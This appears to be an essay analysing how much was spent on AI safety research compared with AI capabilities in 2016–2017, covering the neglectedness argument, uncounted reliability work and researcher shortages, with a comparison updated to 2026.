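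The ratio of 760 to 1 is misleading because much of the start-up money had little to do with research. The largest deal of 2016 was Volkswagen's $300 million investment in Gett, a ride-hailing app that used AI to help send cars where customers needed them. Gett could spend that money on marketing or expanding to new cities. Another company on the CB Insights list searched a wine database by image. Computerworld also mentions a study by the research company Gartner, which found that many vendors were exaggerating the AI in their products.

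Excluding spending on products makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it. If 95% of the $5 billion had gone to things other than AI research, the remaining $250 million would still have been 38 times what the AI safety field spent. That is close to the multiple for DeepMind alone.

Farquhar expected the whole AI safety field to spend $10.5 million in 2017. DeepMind's expenses that year came to almost $1.2 million a day, so it spent as much in nine days. It also gave four universities £8.1 million, or $10.5 million at the exchange rate Business Insider used, to support AI research with no conditions attached.

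Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year for each safety researcher in industry may have been too low. Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff* reports that DeepMind had around 350 employees in December 2016. Dividing its expenses for that year by 350 gives about $610,000 per employee, and the true average was probably higher because DeepMind had fewer people earlier in the year. Doubling Farquhar's figure would lower the multiple in the 2017 comparison with DeepMind from 41 to 34.

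Comparing spending also exaggerates the difference in effort, because researchers at large companies were paid more and used more computing power. DeepMind had over 700 employees by the end of 2017, while 80,000 Hours estimated that the AI safety field had fewer than 100 people. DeepMind was therefore at least seven times as large by headcount, but about 40 times as large by spending. OpenAI's budget of $28.7 million was much closer to the safety field's spending than to DeepMind's.

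Safety researchers were also a very small part of DeepMind. AI Impacts counted three or four full-time safety posts there, a number DeepMind had not confirmed, which was about 1% of the staff at the end of 2016. Because the staff included administrators and healthcare specialists, a fairer comparison might use only employees with doctorates, who made up more than half of the staff a year later. If the proportion was the same in 2016, safety researchers were a little under 2% of that group. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 allowed for about five safety posts, so unless the team grew faster than he expected, its share of the staff fell as DeepMind doubled in size.

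It is harder to tell whether spending on AI safety was catching up. It doubled in 2016, while investment in AI start-ups rose by about 60%. Farquhar expected safety spending to grow by 60% in 2017, a year in which DeepMind's expenses doubled. DeepMind's increase of $220 million was about 20 times the total forecast for safety spending that year.

### The neglectedness argument

Effective altruists often choose between causes by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is and how much progress is possible. A problem is neglected if few people are working on it compared with the useful work to be done. The argument for funding neglected problems is that the first researchers in a field can choose the most promising questions, while later ones have to work on harder or less important ones. An extra dollar should therefore achieve more in a small field than in a large one.

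Before Open Philanthropy's large grants, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) had already described work on the risks of superintelligent machines as mostly neglected, with total funding well under $10 million a year. In a longer profile the next year, Robert Wiblin wrote that billions of dollars were going into making AI more powerful while fewer than 100 people were working on making it safe. He estimated spending on safety at $9 million for 2017 and spending on speeding up AI at over 100 times as much. That ratio was cautious, since 100 times $9 million is $900 million, less than the billions he cited.

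Wiblin expected quick progress because the easiest and most useful discoveries had not yet been made. In AI strategy, where researchers had written very little, he thought a single paper could be a huge contribution. 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at between 1% and 10%, and thought that doubling the effort on safety would reduce that risk by about 1% of its size. On those figures, raising annual funding from $10 million to $20 million would lower the chance of catastrophe by between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

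These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate the argument. Suppose each doubling of the field's budget reduces the risk by the same proportion. Raising the budget from $10 million to $11 million is about a seventh of a doubling. Adding $1 million to a budget of $100 million is about a seventieth, so each dollar does about a tenth as much good.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how much anyone spends on capabilities. Wiblin also pointed out that biomedical research received 26,000 times as much money as AI safety, but a donor can learn very little from that ratio about the value of safety research. If $10 million could pay for all the useful safety work, the field would not be neglected even if billions went to capabilities.

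Open Philanthropy used a more direct test, in which Karnofsky compared the amount of dedicated technical work with the number of open technical questions and thought the work fell well short. He also considered other possible funders. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, government funders seemed to face heavy constraints, and other individual donors were giving less or were interested in different parts of the problem. Several existing organisations could use more money. A year later, Dewey (2017) said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that few other funders had joined, although the growing attention to advanced AI could easily have made the field crowded.

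The size of the capabilities budget matters if safety researchers have a deadline. Critch argued that society was reacting too slowly, because funders had become interested in the social effects of AI only several years after the big successes of deep learning. He wanted this delay to keep shrinking until people could align very capable machines before anyone built them. Wiblin made the related point that if aligning AI takes a series of insights, each depending on the one before, a large budget at the end cannot fully make up for a late start.

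The ratio of spending was a poor guide to whether alignment or capabilities research would finish first, since nobody knew how much work either had left. Making AI safe might take far less effort than making it capable, or far more. Critch's 0.1% figure shows how hard it is to choose a spending target. Taken as a share of world GDP, it was $75 billion, almost twice McKinsey's highest estimate of all corporate investment in AI. There was a strong case for spending more than $9 million on alignment, but neither world GDP nor the capabilities budget could show how much more to spend.

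The gap affected which strategies donors could pursue. When someone asked Dewey whether it would be better to slow AI down, he said Open Philanthropy had no very good way to do so, because so much money and pressure in the rest of society pushed the other way. A donor with $10 million could double spending on safety but hardly change total spending on capabilities.

Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year to OpenAI was only about 0.04% of McKinsey's lower estimate for the industry. That percentage understates the grant's effect, because very few of the companies McKinsey counted were trying to build general AI, and $10 million made much more difference at one of the few laboratories that were. The small percentage therefore gives less support than it seems to for the argument the grant's supporters could make, that it did little harm.

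Researchers who start early in a small field may find the easiest discoveries first, but they can't be sure which ones will matter, a weakness that the neglectedness argument tends to leave out. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied priorities in AI safety at FHI, called this problem "nearsightedness" in the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*. He warned that work meant for a distant future might turn out to be completely confused, and thought people had more influence over situations they could already foresee. If advanced AI were five years away, researchers might do best to focus on essentials such as making current systems easier to understand. If it were 30 years away, they could do more theory but would be more likely to study the wrong kind of system.

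### Safety research that nobody counted

Farquhar's total leaves out work on verification, transparency and similar subjects by people outside the AI safety community. Karnofsky's list of relevant technical problems included both verification and transparency, so by Open Philanthropy's own account of what was useful, Farquhar's total understates the field's size.

In his talk, Dewey illustrated misalignment with a picture of a panda that researchers had altered so that an image recognition program misidentified it. Such pictures, called adversarial examples, had become a very popular topic in machine learning. Dewey said the two technical areas Open Philanthropy most wanted to support were reliability and reward learning, in which a system works out what people want by interacting with them.

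Nobody added up the spending on such work in 2016, but even a small share of public research money would change the comparison. If 5% of the National Science Foundation's money for the division that includes AI had gone to relevant topics, that would have been $9.7 million, more than everything Farquhar counted for the year. Including it would lower the ratio for start-up deals from 760 to about 310, and the ratio for DeepMind from 32 to 13. Counting companies' own work on reliability could lower both ratios much further, since makers of self-driving cars, for example, have to spend heavily on preventing crashes.

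Counting all reliability research as alignment research would be too generous, because most of it was about faults that people could already see. Companies usually fix products that fail in testing, since customers would otherwise complain. Karnofsky was more worried about harmful behaviour that testing would miss. Dewey also said that adversarial examples were a simple illustration and not the full problem. Still, Farquhar was probably too strict in leaving out all reliability research.

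Some researchers told Dewey that the problems of alignment were closely tied to the problems of making AI useful, and that engineers would solve them along the way. If so, much of DeepMind's budget was also paying for alignment, and comparing alignment spending with capabilities spending makes little sense. Others told him that nobody knew how to make progress on many unsolved problems. He thought most AI researchers were somewhere in between.

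Dewey thought early work was worthwhile even if alignment proved easier than expected, because little would be lost. This argument is convincing for spending $10 million, but less so for spending billions.

He agreed that the two kinds of research depended on each other, and said that much safety research needed systems with a certain level of capability. He was especially hopeful about a joint project by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which a system showed people several behaviours and learned from their ratings. Companies later made this method standard in chatbot training. It helped chatbots follow instructions and made them much better products, so money spent on it counts as both alignment and capabilities spending.

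### Money or researchers

Wiblin saw "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers" in technical work. If he was right, more money would not necessarily have produced more research. He told readers with the right skills to do the research themselves. He still considered donating a reasonable choice for other people, mainly because unconventional groups such as MIRI could not get academic grants.

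Farquhar's warning about slow hiring at the new university centres supports the same conclusion, since a centre that is still recruiting can't do more work in its first year just because a donor doubles its grant. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund also faced a delay, as the fund didn't pay out most of their money until August 2018.

The shortage was more serious for some kinds of work than for others. Dewey thought university AI departments already contained people with the skills for alignment research. The departments needed professors who could supervise students, students who wanted to work on the subject, and workshops where they could meet, but each was hard to get without the others. Donors could help by paying for all of them at once. Dewey had found it easier than expected to agree with AI researchers on useful projects, and he planned to offer fellowships to doctoral students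 that autumn.

Dewey was much less confident about strategy. The work required knowledge of international politics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic field trained people in all three. He admitted that Open Philanthropy did not know where to find such people or how to build the field, and described its grants so far as scattered and experimental.

Grantmakers were also in short supply. Karnofsky said in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than funds at Open Philanthropy. Dewey preferred to talk at length with each professor and student before making a grant, because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain. This probably led to better grants, but it limited how many he could make.

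Still, there were plenty of capable people to hire, at least for a famous laboratory that paid well. DeepMind added about 350 people in a single year, more than three times Wiblin's upper estimate of the whole safety field's size. More were on the way, since enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in 30 years (Stanford News, 2017). Safety groups had to persuade some of these people to choose an unfamiliar subject, often for much less money.

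Larger budgets would have helped with the apparent shortage of researchers. Small grants may have put off strong applicants to FLI's 2015 programme, and MIRI missed its fundraising target in 2016, which suggests that the field was partly short of well-paid, secure jobs.

Training researchers takes time, however, and a student who started a doctorate in 2017 with a donor's support might not be an independent researcher until 2022. An extra dollar in 2017 therefore probably did less immediate good than the neglectedness argument implies, unless it went to a group that was ready to hire. It did more good over the longer term if it brought in people who stayed in the field and trained others.

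### The comparison in 2026

Spending on both alignment and capabilities has grown enormously since 2017. The AI safety funders listed in this year's funder bulletin gave about $550 million in 2025, more than DeepMind's entire expenses in 2017. Open Philanthropy's contribution was ten times what it had recommended in 2017. In early 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* gave a figure of around 400 people working directly on the most serious risks, with a likely range of 200 to 1,000. A more recent 80,000 Hours estimate, quoted in the personal notes *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, is a few thousand people, about as many as work for the environmental charity Nature Conservancy.

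Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. Every $100 billion of that is about 180 times what the listed safety funders gave in 2025. Figures for private investment in AI would miss most of this spending because they leave out companies' own research, listed companies and data centres, as Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* explains. AI safety is still tiny compared with the industry, but its small size is now a weaker reason to give to it. The field's funding is roughly 10 to 50 times what it was in 2017, depending on whether one compares grants or spending. If each doubling of funding still reduced the risk by the same proportion, an extra $1 million would now do only a tenth to a fiftieth as much as it did in 2017.
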